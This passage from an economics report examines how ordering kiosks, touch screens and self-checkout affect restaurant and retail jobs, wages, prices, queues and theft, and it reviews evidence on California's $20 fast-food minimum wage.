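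| Left from each order after ingredients | Kiosks | Customers per hour | Cashiers | Cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | No | 91.2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| $6.00 | Yes | 91.5 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| $1.65 | No | 51.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| $1.65 | Yes | 62.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

At $6 an order, the restaurant loses about one job in twelve. At $1.65 it gains a third of a job, but before it bought the kiosks it made only about 50 cents an hour in profit, without paying any rent. The restaurant gains jobs below about $1.71 an order and loses them above it. Other assumptions would change that threshold, but with these numbers kiosks create jobs only at a restaurant close to shutting down.

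Gao and Su recommend kiosks where customers don't much mind waiting and phone or web ordering where they do. In a later model, *Omnichannel Services*, online orders raise revenue but interfere with service to walk-in customers.

The tablet chain provides little support for the first step in this argument, since shorter meals did not bring in more parties. The evidence is indirect, because people choosing a sit-down dinner may care less about speed than people buying lunch at a counter. The restaurants may also have had free tables most of the time.

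### Order size and queues at the kiosk

Kiosks can also raise sales by prompting customers to buy more. An executive at the kiosk maker Grubbrr told Restaurant Dive that kiosk orders are 12% to 22% larger across the brands it sees. Shake Shack's chief executive has said that a kiosk always offers the milkshake or fries, while a cashier facing 40 people may not. Neither source is neutral, and customers who already plan to order more may be more likely to use a kiosk. The 1% effect in the tablet study is far smaller, although waiters at that chain still took most of the orders.

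People may order less at a kiosk when others are waiting behind them. In the second of three online experiments with American adults in *Lined up?* (Lee and Lu, 2023), 254 people chose a meal on a website that imitated a kiosk, after reading either that other customers were waiting behind them or that nobody was. Those told there was a line ordered $15.41 of food on average, compared with $17.92 for the others. The difference is $2.51, or 14%, and the 95% interval implied by the paper's test runs from about $0.60 to $4.40. Familiar items made up 68% of what people chose with a line and 54% without one.

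Only the first experiment, with 200 people, compared kiosks with cashiers. A line made people feel more rushed at a kiosk, and the extra pressure led them to order faster and choose familiar items. But the line's effect on how much they intended to spend did not differ significantly between kiosks and cashiers. A restaurant that replaces a cashier with a kiosk may therefore lose no more sales to queues than it did before, although Temple University (2024), where the research took place, presents the effect of queues as a problem with kiosks.

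Nobody in these experiments paid for or ate anything. Lee and Lu also cite an earlier cafeteria study in which people spent more when many others were behind them, perhaps because they could choose from the shelves while they queued. Their third experiment, with 371 people, suggests that having one line feed several kiosks is a cheap fix. Customers felt less need to rush than when each kiosk had its own line, presumably because no single customer was holding everybody up.

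### US fast-food employment

American fast-food and fast-casual restaurants (counter-service chains such as Shake Shack) had nearly 150,000 (3%) more jobs in 2024 than before the pandemic, according to official statistics cited in Salon's *Our evolving relationship with self-checkouts and self-service kiosks*. This implies a workforce of a little over 5 million. Restaurant Dive reports that employment in all US restaurants grew from 10.5 million to 12.3 million in the ten years after Panera became one of the first big chains to install kiosks widely.

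The fast-food figure can't show whether kiosks have reduced job opportunities, although Salon takes it as a sign that they haven't. It combines the effect of kiosks with other changes, including how often people eat out and how many restaurants open. Suppose kiosks had cut staff by 5% in half of all fast-food restaurants. That would have removed about 125,000 jobs, but the industry would still have grown by 150,000 jobs if other changes had added 275,000. Kiosks could instead have created some of the new jobs.

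A national employment total also counts workers rather than the hours they work, and it doesn't show when workers change tasks. Chains say they have moved cashiers to the kitchen, to the dining area or to helping customers with the kiosks. RJ Hottovy, an analyst at the data firm Placer.ai, said restaurants often use the labour saved by kiosks to handle mobile orders and deliveries. Without kiosks, restaurants might have hired more people for that work, and the jobs they didn't add would not appear as layoffs.

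### Where the extra revenue goes

If ingredients cost 30% of sales, the owner of the tablet chain keeps about 11 cents of the extra 30 cents per bill. About 9 cents goes to suppliers and roughly 10 cents to the device maker, based on the payments assumed in the 2017 draft. The owner's share is 0.4% of the bill, which is still worth having when restaurant profit margins are between 1% and 7%. The draft's estimate of $5 million in monthly profit is much too high because it assumes a 3% rise in sales and doesn't deduct the cost of ingredients.

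Waiters gain a little through tips, which stayed at about the same percentage of the bill. A 15% tip on an extra 30 cents is 4.5 cents, so at two and a half bills an hour each waiter gets about 11 cents more an hour. Cooks get nothing unless the restaurant pays them for more hours. The tablets did not lead to more dishes per bill, but Stoffers reports in *Entrepreneur* that kiosks at fast-food restaurants have brought larger and more customised orders and a heavier workload in the kitchen. Unless the owner adds shifts, the same cooks do that extra work for the same hourly pay.

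The biggest gain may be diners' time, which sales figures leave out. With about two people per bill, a meal that is five and a half minutes shorter saves them eleven minutes in total, worth $2.75 at $15 an hour, or nine times the rise in the bill. This counts as a gain only if the diners wanted to leave sooner. That seems likely if they would have spent the time trying to get a waiter's attention, but not if they cut a conversation short.

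Tablets that raise sales are less likely to lower prices than machines that cut costs, because selling someone a more expensive drink doesn't make the drink cheaper to supply. Competition could still reduce the owner's share of the gains, since the chain's advantage shrinks as rivals install their own tablets. Some of the extra 30 cents diners spend may also come out of their spending at other restaurants.

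## McDonald's touch screens and California's $20 fast-food wage

If restaurants buy kiosks to save on wages, kiosks should spread fastest where governments raise the minimum wage. McDonald's is a good test because its roughly 14,000 American restaurants sell the same food in much the same way but face many different minimum wages. *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2021) used a telephone survey that reached between 71% and 80% of these restaurants each year from 2016 to 2020. Interviewers asked what entry-level crew earned, what a Big Mac cost and, from 2017, whether customers could order on a touch screen.

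### Touch screens and the minimum wage

Touch screens spread from 20% of restaurants in 2017 to 53% in 2018 and 73% in 2020. States and cities often raised their minimum wages in the same years, but the restaurants affected did not get screens any sooner. In the yearly data, a restaurant's chance of installing screens was about 1.7 percentage points lower after a 10% rise in the minimum wage, with a 95% confidence interval from -3.4 points to just below zero.

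Restaurants may take longer than a year to react, so Ashenfelter and Jurajda also compared 2020 with 2010, when they assume no restaurant had screens. The estimated effect over the decade was almost exactly zero. For a 10% higher minimum wage, the confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.6 percentage points in the share of restaurants with screens to an increase of the same size.

This is strong evidence about which restaurants got screens first, but weaker evidence about why McDonald's wanted them. The method compares restaurants, so it misses any cause they all share. If head office developed the screens because it expected wages to rise across the country, and installed them on a national timetable, the study would still find no link between wages and screens. The survey also records only whether a restaurant has screens, not how many, or how many cashiers still work beside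 them.

McDonald's gave a different motive. A spokesperson quoted by Reason said customers seem to place larger orders at kiosks, and that restaurants were moving some employees into table service. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but larger orders would explain why local wages made no difference, since a bigger order is worth about the same to the owner whether the crew earns $9 or $14 an hour.

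In 2018, hourly pay for crew at McDonald's restaurants with touch screens was within about 0.6% of the pay for crew elsewhere in the same state. Yoon found lower monthly pay among part-timers at Korean restaurants with kiosks. The McDonald's survey shows no similar gap in hourly pay, but it did not cover hours, so monthly pay could still have differed.

### From wages to the price of a Big Mac

McDonald's customers paid for most of the wage increases. After a 10% rise in the minimum wage, crew pay rose by 6.8% and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%. Some restaurants that already paid more than the new minimum raised wages anyway, usually by enough to stay the same distance above it.

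The pass-through rate implied by these figures depends on labour's share of a restaurant's costs. An average Big Mac cost about $4.72 in 2018, so a 1.4% increase is 6.5 cents. If labour makes up 30% of costs, as an earlier study of American restaurants suggests, 6.8% higher pay raises costs by about 2%, or 9.6 cents per burger (treating the price as equal to the cost). Customers then pay 68% of the increase and the owner absorbs the other 3 cents. If labour makes up only 20%, costs rise by 6.4 cents and customers pay all of it.

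Ashenfelter and Jurajda describe the result as near-full pass-through, but they put labour's share of costs at 20%, and 30% is the better figure. They infer the 20% from how strongly prices respond to wages, which equals labour's share only if pass-through is full. With labour at 30% of costs, the interval for pass-through is wide, from 37% to 98%. The true figure may well lie in the upper half, because the calculation assumes everyone got the crew's 6.8% raise, and managers probably got less.

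Higher prices offset only part of the workers' gains. After a 10% rise in the minimum wage, an hour's pay bought about 5% more Big Macs than before.

The pass-through rate at McDonald's was about the same whether one owner held most of a county's branches or many owners shared them, and whether or not many Burger King, KFC and Wendy's restaurants were nearby. Hamermesh's case for self-checkout relies on competition to push savings into prices, which might suggest that pass-through varies with how much competition a restaurant faces. One possible explanation is that most American counties have enough places to eat for competition to be fairly strong.

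Employers may also pay for part of a wage increase out of their own margins. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2023) studied fast-food restaurants during a seven-year rise in minimum wages to $15. It found higher pay, no job losses and fewer workers leaving, and wages at McDonald's rose faster than prices. The paper concludes that employers had been using their power over wages, which economists call monopsony, to pay less than they could afford. The comparison of wages with prices isn't enough to establish this, because labour is only part of the cost of a burger, so wages rise faster than prices even when customers pay for the whole increase.

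### Jobs after California's $20 wage

On 1 April 2024, California raised the minimum wage for many fast-food workers from $16 to $20. The law, AB 1228, covers chains with at least 60 locations nationwide and exempts branches inside supermarkets, hotels and airports. Average pay rose by much less than the 25% increase in the minimum because many restaurants already paid more than $16. In-N-Out, for example, offered new workers $17.50 in 2023 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*).

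Economists disagree about how many jobs the law eliminated. In *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, Clemens, Edwards and Meer (2025) estimated a loss of 18,000 jobs, or 3.2%, by September 2024. A revised version by Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, uses two official sources, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The estimated losses are 3% and 1.5%, respectively, after one year and about 3.5% in both sources after two years.

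*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) uses the same two sources and finds that pay rose by about 7% with little or no loss of jobs. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the own-wage elasticity ranges from −0.29 to +0.26, so a 7% pay rise would mean between 2% fewer jobs and 1.8% more. Rogelberg reports a study by Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that weekly pay rose by 11% and employment did not fall.

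The largest estimated employment loss comes from mobile phone data. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can't Wait*, counted phones that stayed at a restaurant for more than four hours, assuming that most belonged to staff. These visits fell by about 8% at fast-food restaurants relative to full-service restaurants and shops in the same counties. The fall began soon after September 2023, when the state announced the law.

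The table shows the main estimates on one scale. The percentage changes for Dube come from Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of Dube's paper. The elasticities for Clemens and colleagues and for Pandit assume that pay rose 7%, as Dube estimates.

| Estimate | Change in jobs or staffing | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, Quarterly Census, one year | −3% | −0.43 |
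| Clemens and colleagues, Workforce Indicators, one year | −1.5% | −0.21 |
| Clemens and colleagues, both sources, two years | −3.5% | −0.50 |
| Dube, Quarterly Census, ordinary comparison | −1.4% | −0.19 |
| Dube, Quarterly Census, reweighted states | −0.3% | −0.04 |
| Pandit, phone locations | −8% | −1.14 |

Part of the disagreement is about which states to compare with California. Dube's ordinary comparison uses 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 applies. The reweighted version weights those states so that their combined fast-food employment best matches California's before the law, which gives Idaho 61% of the weight and Utah 22%. A good match in the past is a reason to trust the result, but the result then depends heavily on nothing unusual happening to restaurants in Idaho.

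Another part comes from how the Quarterly Census counts workers. It includes everyone a business pays during the pay period containing the 12th of the month, so if one worker leaves and another takes over within that period, it counts both. Dube finds that far fewer workers left their jobs. According to Altiorem, the share leaving each quarter fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, from a starting level of 25% to 30%. Lower turnover reduces the double counting, which looks like a loss of jobs. But with two-week pay periods, even if restaurants replaced every leaver at once, the count would fall by only about 0.5% to 0.9%. Double counting also doesn't explain the 3.5% loss that the Workforce Indicators show after two years.

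Timing may explain more, because the Workforce Indicators that Dube used end in December 2024, nine months after the wage rose, and so would miss later losses. But a longer period also leaves more time for other things to affect California. Reich points to immigration raids, after which private employment in the state fell by 3.1%, according to a study from the University of California, Merced.

Pandit's estimate is the hardest to accept at face value. His main check is that long visits and official employment correlate above 0.97 across counties, but big counties have more of both, so this doesn't show that the two move together over time. The data also seem to pick up only a couple of long visits a week at a typical fast-food restaurant, far fewer than the shifts its staff work. And because all his comparisons are within California, if customers were moving from fast food to other restaurants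 nationwide, he would attribute that to the law. However, exempt fast-food outlets inside supermarkets and airports showed no such fall, which supports the law as the explanation.

Shorter hours could reconcile some of these results. UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports that many fast-food workers may now have fewer hours, and that many franchises have stopped offering overtime. The Quarterly Census doesn't record hours or hourly pay. If total hours fell by 8% while the number of workers stayed the same, hourly pay would have had to rise by about 16% for pay per worker to rise by 7%. That is possible, since the law raised the minimum wage by 25%.

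A loss of 1% to 3% of jobs fits more of this evidence than either no loss or a loss of 8%. The first estimate by Clemens and colleagues implies a workforce of about 560,000, so a loss of that size would be roughly 6,000 to 17,000 jobs. Fast-food workers as a group would still have earned more, because even if employment fell by 3.5%, a 7% rise in pay per worker would raise total pay by about 3%.

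### Menu prices in California

Customers paid for at least part of the wage increase through higher prices, though estimates of the price increase also differ. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, compared four Californian metropolitan areas with 17 elsewhere. By December 2024, restaurant prices had risen by 3.3% to 3.6% more in the Californian areas, while grocery prices had not diverged. Reich found an increase of only 1.5% on menus from the delivery service DoorDash, or about six cents on a $4 item.

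Wages alone don't easily explain the higher estimate. If labour is 30% of a restaurant's costs, the 7% pay rise reported by Dube adds 2.1% to total costs, and the 11% reported by Reich adds 3.3%. The price increase of 3.3% to 3.6% is an average for all restaurants, including those the law does not cover. For fast food alone, the Cato Institute quotes an increase of 4.9% to 5.1%, which is 1.5 to 2.4 times the added cost. Clemens and colleagues suggest that fast-food restaurants also changed their production methods and the quality of their food. Other restaurant-specific costs may also have risen faster in California, which a comparison of grocery prices would not reveal.

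Reich's figure is more consistent with the McDonald's data. A 1.5% price rise would cover about 45% of the cost increase if pay rose by 11%, and 71% if pay rose by 7%.

Owners may recover some of the rest through lower turnover. Rogelberg cites an estimate that replacing a fast-food worker costs $5,864. At that cost, the drop in departures that Dube found would save $700 to $1,400 a year per job, while a 7% raise on a $25,000 salary costs $1,750. The estimate looks too high for work that people can learn in a few days, but if the true cost were a third as much, the savings would still cover about an eighth to a quarter of the raise.

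Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) argues that higher prices, not robots, caused the job losses. Earlier research suggests that people buy 0.8% less restaurant food when prices rise by 1%. At that rate, the larger price estimate implies that fast-food sales fell by about 4%, close to the estimated 3.2% drop in employment. The match is suggestive, but the drop in sales is calculated rather than measured. With Reich's estimate of the price increase, sales would fall by only 1.2%, so machines or shorter opening hours could explain some of the lost jobs.

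### Kiosks in California, robots in factories

No study seems to have measured whether California's law led restaurants to install more kiosks. The head of the kiosk maker Grubbrr told Food On Demand, in *California's $20 Minimum Wage Spurs Kiosk Demand at Fast Food Restaurants*, that demand was "off the charts", but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Stephen Owen, who led the Santa Cruz research at more than 100 restaurants, says restaurants are adopting labour-replacing technology at an accelerating pace (The Washington Times, 2026). His team interviewed managers and owners and looked at their records, but without restaurants outside California for comparison, it is hard to separate the law's effect from an existing trend. An expert interviewed by CNN (2024) expected the law to speed up changes that were coming anyway. Pandit told Northeastern Global News, in *What happened after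 the fast-food pay raise in California?*, that customers may find more kiosks at Taco Bell or McDonald's, but this is a guess, since phone location data doesn't show whether a restaurant has installed kiosks.

A better test would compare how the number of kiosks changed after April 2024 in chains just above and just below the law's 60-location threshold, or in covered and exempt branches. McDonald's would be a poor choice for this test because nearly three quarters of its restaurants already had touch screens by 2020.

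In manufacturing, higher minimum wages do seem to increase the use of robots. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked records of robot imports to census data on American factories from 1992 to 2021. They compared similar firms on either side of state borders, where local economies are alike but minimum wages differ. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to its average. If 50 factories in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would after the increase.

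The equivalent figure for McDonald's is less than 1% in either direction, though wages can affect adoption less when most branches get the technology within three years. The gap could also be real, because the two industries face different competition. A factory often competes with producers in places where wages have not risen, so it can't easily raise its prices and has to cut costs. A McDonald's competes mostly with nearby restaurants that face the same minimum wage, so it can pass much of the increase on to customers and has less need to automate.

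### When the cost change is a saving

Customers pay about 70% of a wage increase, but savings from automation may reach them at a different rate. If they also received 70% of those savings, customers of the hypothetical shop with self-checkout would get $35,000 a year in lower prices, slightly less than the $37,500 worth of time they lose.

A minimum wage raises costs for many competing restaurants at once, so each can charge more without losing many customers to the others. A kiosk at first lowers costs only for the restaurant that buys it, so the owner can keep prices the same until rivals cut their costs too. California's law falls between these cases because it did not require independent restaurants near the big chains to raise pay.

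The kind of cost also matters because, in standard theory, a firm sets its price according to the cost of serving one more customer. A general wage increase raises that cost wherever more customers require more kitchen or counter hours, but a kiosk lowers it only if the restaurant would otherwise have added cashier hours as orders grew. A small restaurant that needs one person at the counter all day pays the same wage whether it sells 50 meals or 100, so replacing that person with a kiosk raises its profit but gives the owner little reason to cut prices.

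In the McDonald's survey, Big Macs cost the same in 2018 at restaurants with touch screens as at those without, to within about 0.4%, or two cents, and the other years give nearly identical results. If labour makes up 30% of costs and the screens cut labour costs by 5%, after subtracting the cost of the screens, the saving would be about seven cents per Big Mac. A price cut of that size would have shown up in the survey. The screens may have saved much less than that, or the owners may have kept the money. It is also possible that restaurants with higher costs got screens first, and that a price cut brought them level with the rest.

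## Self-checkout in shops and supermarkets

Self-checkout turns more of an employee's job into unpaid customer work than a McDonald's touch screen does, because customers scan, weigh and bag the goods as well as choosing and paying for them. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) dates the first machines in American supermarkets to Kroger stores in Atlanta in 1986. The share of supermarkets with self-checkout rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, according to *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025). That paper also cites an industry measure that 96% of grocery stores now have self-checkout and that 29% of grocery transactions go through it. Knowledge at Wharton cites another study that found 55% of transactions in 2022, so even the basic facts about usage are uncertain.

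### Cashiers at a Korean office-supplies chain

Self-checkout is common, but there is very little research on how it affects jobs. The only causal estimate of its effect on the number of cashiers seems to be in *From Human Cashiers to Machine* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). They used daily sales records from 20 shops of a South Korean office-supplies chain, from January 2021 to May 2023. Three of the shops installed self-checkout, in January 2022, October 2022 and February 2023. Kim and colleagues compared these three with the other 17 in a difference-in-differences analysis, then repeated it with smaller, more closely matched comparison groups.

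| Outcome at staffed tills | All 20 shops | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases per day | −15.9% | −14.8% |
| Average value of a purchase | +7.4% | +4.7% |
| Cashiers per day | −4.1% | +0.7% |
| Purchases per cashier | −9.9% | −16.1% |

Kim and colleagues report fewer cashiers in their abstract and results, but their introduction and conclusion call staffing stable and infer that the machines support workers rather than replace them. Their main estimate is a clear fall. The closest match shows no clear change (95% interval −1.7% to +3.1%), but looser matches again show a fall of about 3%.

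The main figures aren't quite consistent either. If purchases fell by 15.9% and cashiers by 4.1%, each cashier should have rung up about 12% fewer purchases, not 9.9%. A likely explanation is that Kim and colleagues added one to each number before taking logarithms, which makes changes look smaller when a shop has only two or three cashiers. In that case, the real fall in cashiers was nearer 6%. With an average of 2.6 cashiers a day, a 6% fall means one fewer cashier on one day a week.

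Self-checkout machines took over about 16% of the purchases that cashiers had handled, but reduced the number of cashiers by only 4% to 6%. A shop with two or three cashiers can't easily cut their number by 16%, and somebody has to help customers at the machines. The gap was largest at busy times, when purchases at staffed tills fell by 16% and the number of cashiers by only 2.9%. In quiet hours, they fell by 8.4% and 5.7%.

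The figures for purchases per cashier leave out sales at the self-checkout machines, so the drop doesn't mean that the shops became less productive. If all the missing purchases moved to the machines, each shop sold as much as before with 4% to 6% fewer cashiers, which is a small gain in labour productivity before subtracting the cost of the machines.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the larger purchases at staffed tills could reflect a shift toward bulk buying. A simpler explanation is that people with small baskets moved to the machines. If total sales stayed the same, this would account for the whole 7.4% increase even if the purchases that moved were worth as much as about 60% of the average.

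These findings are tentative. The published margins of error appear to treat 13,005 shop-days as independent observations, but only three shops installed self-checkout, and one of them had its machines for just four months before the data ended. A new manager at one of the three could produce a 4% change in staffing. The study also counts as a cashier anyone who rang up at least one sale that day, so a cashier who moved to the stockroom counts as a loss, but cutting a cashier's shift from eight hours to four doesn't change the count.

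### Jobs that shops leave unfilled

American employment figures show no obvious job losses from self-checkout. In *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, Andrews found that grocery employment fell between 2000 and 2004 and between 2008 and 2010, but recovered each time. Andrews attributes both falls to recessions and takes the recoveries as a sign that self-checkout was not eliminating jobs. But total employment can hide a loss of cashiers. If cashiers make up a third of a supermarket's staff and self-checkout removes 5% of them, total employment falls by less than 2%, which a few years of population growth would mask. *Is the Cashier Industry Checked Out?*, an undergraduate thesis by Sheil (2025), compared American states and found fewer cashiers where self-checkout had grown, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

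Andrews's interviews are more informative than the national totals. He spoke to 15 managers at seven shops of a unionised chain in the Northeast, and to the president of the local union. Most managers said self-checkout had not reduced staffing and that they struggled to find workers. One said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could. The chain's starting wage was $6.60 an hour, while nearby fast-food restaurants paid $9 or $10.

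Another manager explained how the chain still made savings. It had told its shops not to cut anyone's hours when the machines arrived, but to be slower to replace people who left. If a cashier who worked 20 hours a week quit, those hours disappeared, while a colleague on 35 hours kept all of them. The union contract also encouraged this, because it barred the chain from taking existing employees off the payroll because of electronic checkouts but did not require it to fill vacancies.

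When a shop uses self-checkout to hire fewer people rather than lay anyone off, the losers are mostly the people it would have hired. Many would have been young, since workers aged 16 to 24 held about a third of American grocery jobs in 2006. They have no layoff to report, and many will not know that they lost anything. The manager of a small convenience store on a military base described a similar case to Moradi and colleagues. When one of the store's three employees retired, the manager asked for a replacement, but the general manager installed a self-checkout machine instead and joked that it was the third employee.

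British supermarkets added technology and staff at the same time. *Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets* (Winton, Howcroft and Rubery, 2025) uses interviews and newspaper reports to follow the industry from before the pandemic to just after it. Employers met the surge in demand mainly by hiring flexible workers they could later let go, rather than investing in long-term automation. This suggests that a labour shortage doesn't always lead employers to buy machines. The study can't show how many people the supermarkets would have hired without self-checkout, because food sales were rising so fast.

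There seems to be no causal study of how self-checkout affects hours, wages or prices. The lack of evidence on prices matters most for the dispute between Acemoglu and Hamermesh, because in Hamermesh's opinion competition will turn the savings into lower prices. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) quotes the opposite opinion from a scholar, Lajante, who argues that companies save on labour and also collect valuable data on what people buy, and that this value may never reach consumers.

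The Korean data probably do not support the point about data collection. Kim and colleagues report that the share of customers not registered with the loyalty scheme fell by 16.6%, and suggest that self-checkout encourages people to register. But purchases at staffed tills fell by about 17% among unregistered customers and 19% among registered ones, so the unregistered share there can hardly have changed. The 16.6% is probably a fall in the number of unregistered customers at the tills, most of whom may have moved to the machines.

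### The work that remains

Workers in shops with self-checkout are more likely to say their shop is understaffed. Eom and Schneider drew on the Shift Project, which surveys hourly workers at large American retail and restaurant companies. Among 14,778 workers, 29% of those with self-checkout said their workplace "always" had too few people to get the work done, compared with 23% of those without it. Including those who answered "often", the figures were 61% and 52%.

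Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout often leads to understaffing, but their data show only an association. They adjust for each worker's age, education, pay, schedule and other characteristics, but do not list the employer or type of shop among these. Understaffing varies widely by employer, with 3% of workers at Trader Joe's saying their shop was always understaffed, compared with 47% at the pharmacy chain CVS. Self-checkout is also far more common in grocery stores (58% of workers) than in clothes shops (5%). A company that can't find enough cashiers, or prefers to run its shops with very few people, also has more reason to buy the machines. The survey recruits through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which may attract people with complaints, though that would matter less for a comparison between two groups of workers.

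Workers with self-checkout were also 14% more likely to say customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12% more likely to say customers often bullied them. Understaffing can explain only part of this. About 26% of workers in always-understaffed workplaces reported disrespect, compared with 12% elsewhere. Even if understaffing caused that whole difference, a rise of six percentage points in the share of workers in always-understaffed workplaces would increase the number of disrespected workers by only about 5%, not 14%. The rest might come from the machines, or from other differences between shops that have them and shops that don't.

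Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 people across 15 states who had worked at both staffed tills and self-checkout, and the interviews suggest why the machines could cause trouble. A cashier at a till serves one customer at a time and follows a routine. An employee at self-checkout watches four or more customers and usually talks to one only when there is a problem, such as a false theft alarm or a beer that needs an age check. The customer is often already annoyed. Some cashiers coped by blaming the machine or by disguising a check for theft as unusually helpful service.

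Work at the staffed tills became harder too, because customers with a few items moved to the machines and left cashiers with the full trolleys. This matches the larger purchases in the Korean data. Cashiers will also seem slower to a manager who compares scanning times before and after self-checkout, even if they work just as fast.

Some cashiers disliked the change, but several preferred standing at self-checkout to lifting and scanning, and one enjoyed the quiet spells after a rush. Of the 22 cashiers interviewed, 20 were still in the job, so the interviews leave out nearly everyone who lost or left it because of self-checkout. One manager said that head office had cut the budget for checkout staff, and that nobody noticed because the shop had never managed to fill those hours.

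### Scanning time and queueing time

Customers are much slower than cashiers at the checkout. In *It's Not Easy Being Green*, Taylor (2017) studied how rules on carrier bags affected 53 Californian supermarkets and recorded how long purchases took on weekend afternoons in 2011. The table gives her average times for shops that later came under the bag rules and for shops that did not.

| Type of till | Minutes per purchase | Items per purchase |
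|---|---|---|
| Staffed, full service | 1.9–2.0 | 19 |
| Staffed, express | 1.4–1.5 | 8–9 |
| Self-checkout | 3.7–4.0 | 6–7 |

A purchase at self-checkout took more than two and a half times as long as one in an express lane, despite having fewer items. Self-checkout was also slower around Washington, DC, where purchases with a cashier were 100 seconds shorter on average, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*. Lusher and colleagues found that a staffed purchase there takes about 60 seconds plus 3 seconds for each item, so 6.5 items should take about 80 seconds.

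These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Taylor measures each purchase from its start until the next one starts at the same till, so idle time counts as part of the purchase. She chose the busiest hours of the week to keep these gaps short, but a self-checkout machine may still stand free for a while before the next shopper notices. However, customers would match a cashier's 80 seconds only if the machines stood idle for nearly two thirds of those hours.

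In the hypothetical shop from earlier in the report, self-checkout adds 30 seconds per purchase. If it adds 100 seconds, customers lose about 8,300 hours a year instead of 2,500. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $125,000, two and a half times what the shop saves.

Self-checkout can shorten the queue even though each customer takes longer to check out, because a shop can run several machines for the cost of one cashier. At Taylor's speeds, one express cashier serves about 42 customers an hour, while four machines watched by one employee serve about 62. Replacing one till with four machines therefore makes the queue move faster, but replacing two tills with the same four machines cuts capacity from about 84 customers an hour to 62.

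By the same figures, self-checkout saves little paid time per purchase. An express cashier spends 1.4 minutes on a purchase, while an employee watching four machines spends just under one. At $15 an hour, the shop saves about 12 cents in wages, and the customer spends 2.4 more minutes at the till, worth 60 cents. The two amounts are equal only if the machines stand idle half the time. These figures leave out the price of the machines for the shop and any shorter wait for the customer.

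Shorter waits could be a large benefit, because small changes in checkout speed have a large effect on waiting times when a shop is busy. Taylor (2020), in *A Mixed Bag*, found that the bag rules slowed each purchase by only 3%, or about 3.6 seconds. But each customer also had to wait for everyone ahead to finish, so the total time in line and at the till rose by about a minute. Taylor attributes this to shops already having most of their tills open at peak times. By the same logic, a few extra machines on a Saturday afternoon could save shoppers far more time than they spend scanning, though the machines save almost none on a quiet Tuesday when there is no queue.

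No study seems to have measured queues before and after self-checkout arrived. Queues in the Korean shops may well have become shorter, because each cashier had about 10% fewer customers and only slightly bigger baskets to scan. The American survey suggests that queues became longer, if understaffed shops also close tills. A shopper who spends 2.4 minutes scanning saves time only if they avoid waiting behind at least one full trolley in the staffed line.

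Some people choose self-checkout for privacy rather than speed. Cardinali, Lusher, Taylor and Villas-Boas (2025) studied the Washington shops between 2008 and 2011, when self-checkout was new there. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reports that shoppers used it for 19% of all items, but for 42% of condoms and 43% of pregnancy tests. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's *Does automation reduce stigma?* (2025), this privacy is worth 8.5 cents of extra time, or about 20 seconds at $15 an hour. *What Do You Buy When No One's Watching?* found that sales of embarrassing or unhealthy items, including candy, rose by 10% to 15% in two grocery stores that installed self-checkout, relative to other items and other stores.

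The Washington shoppers preferred a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and heavy bags of dog food. Taylor, who co-wrote the study, concludes that customers do best when a shop offers both cashiers and self-checkout. Shops could also have cashiers scan the items, since they are faster at it, and have customers pay at a machine, as in *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers*.

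### Theft and honest mistakes

Shops can also lose money at self-checkout when customers enter the wrong code or leave items unscanned. One of Andrews's managers described people weighing shrimp at $10.99 a pound and entering the code for bananas at 79 cents. On five pounds of shrimp, the shop loses $51, nearly eight hours' pay for a new cashier at that chain. Other customers forget to scan items on the bottom of the trolley, or leave thinking they have paid. A bookkeeper told Moradi and colleagues that thieves sometimes work in pairs. One deliberately sets off an alarm, and the other leaves without scanning everything while the employee deals with it.

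At the loss rates that Knowledge at Wharton cites, the extra losses at the machines would cost the hypothetical shop $50,000 a year at shelf prices, which is as much as the machines save it. The true cost is usually lower, because the shop loses only what it paid the supplier when a thief would not otherwise have bought the goods. If the goods cost the shop 75% of their shelf price, it would lose $37,500 and still come out $12,500 ahead.

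Removing the machines would not recover all of that loss either. People who plan to steal have good reason to choose self-checkout, and some of them would otherwise steal in another way, such as hiding goods in a coat. The gap in loss rates therefore overstates how much theft the machines cause.

The loss to society is much smaller than the loss to the shop, because someone still consumes the stolen goods. Most of the $37,500 moves from the owner to the people who took the goods or, if the owner raises prices to cover it, from honest customers to dishonest ones. Honest mistakes also move money, sometimes at the customer's expense. One cashier had to correct a shopper who had scanned ordinary lemons as organic.

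Some of the cost of theft is waste, though. People steal things they wouldn't have thought worth buying, and shops spend money on cameras, scales and guards that produce nothing. Honest customers lose time to false alarms, and employees face angry or violent people. If the hypothetical shop opens 100 hours a week and pays $15 an hour, an extra employee to watch the machines would cost $78,000 a year. That is more than the shop loses to theft, so the owner may sensibly tolerate the losses.

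### Shops that cut back

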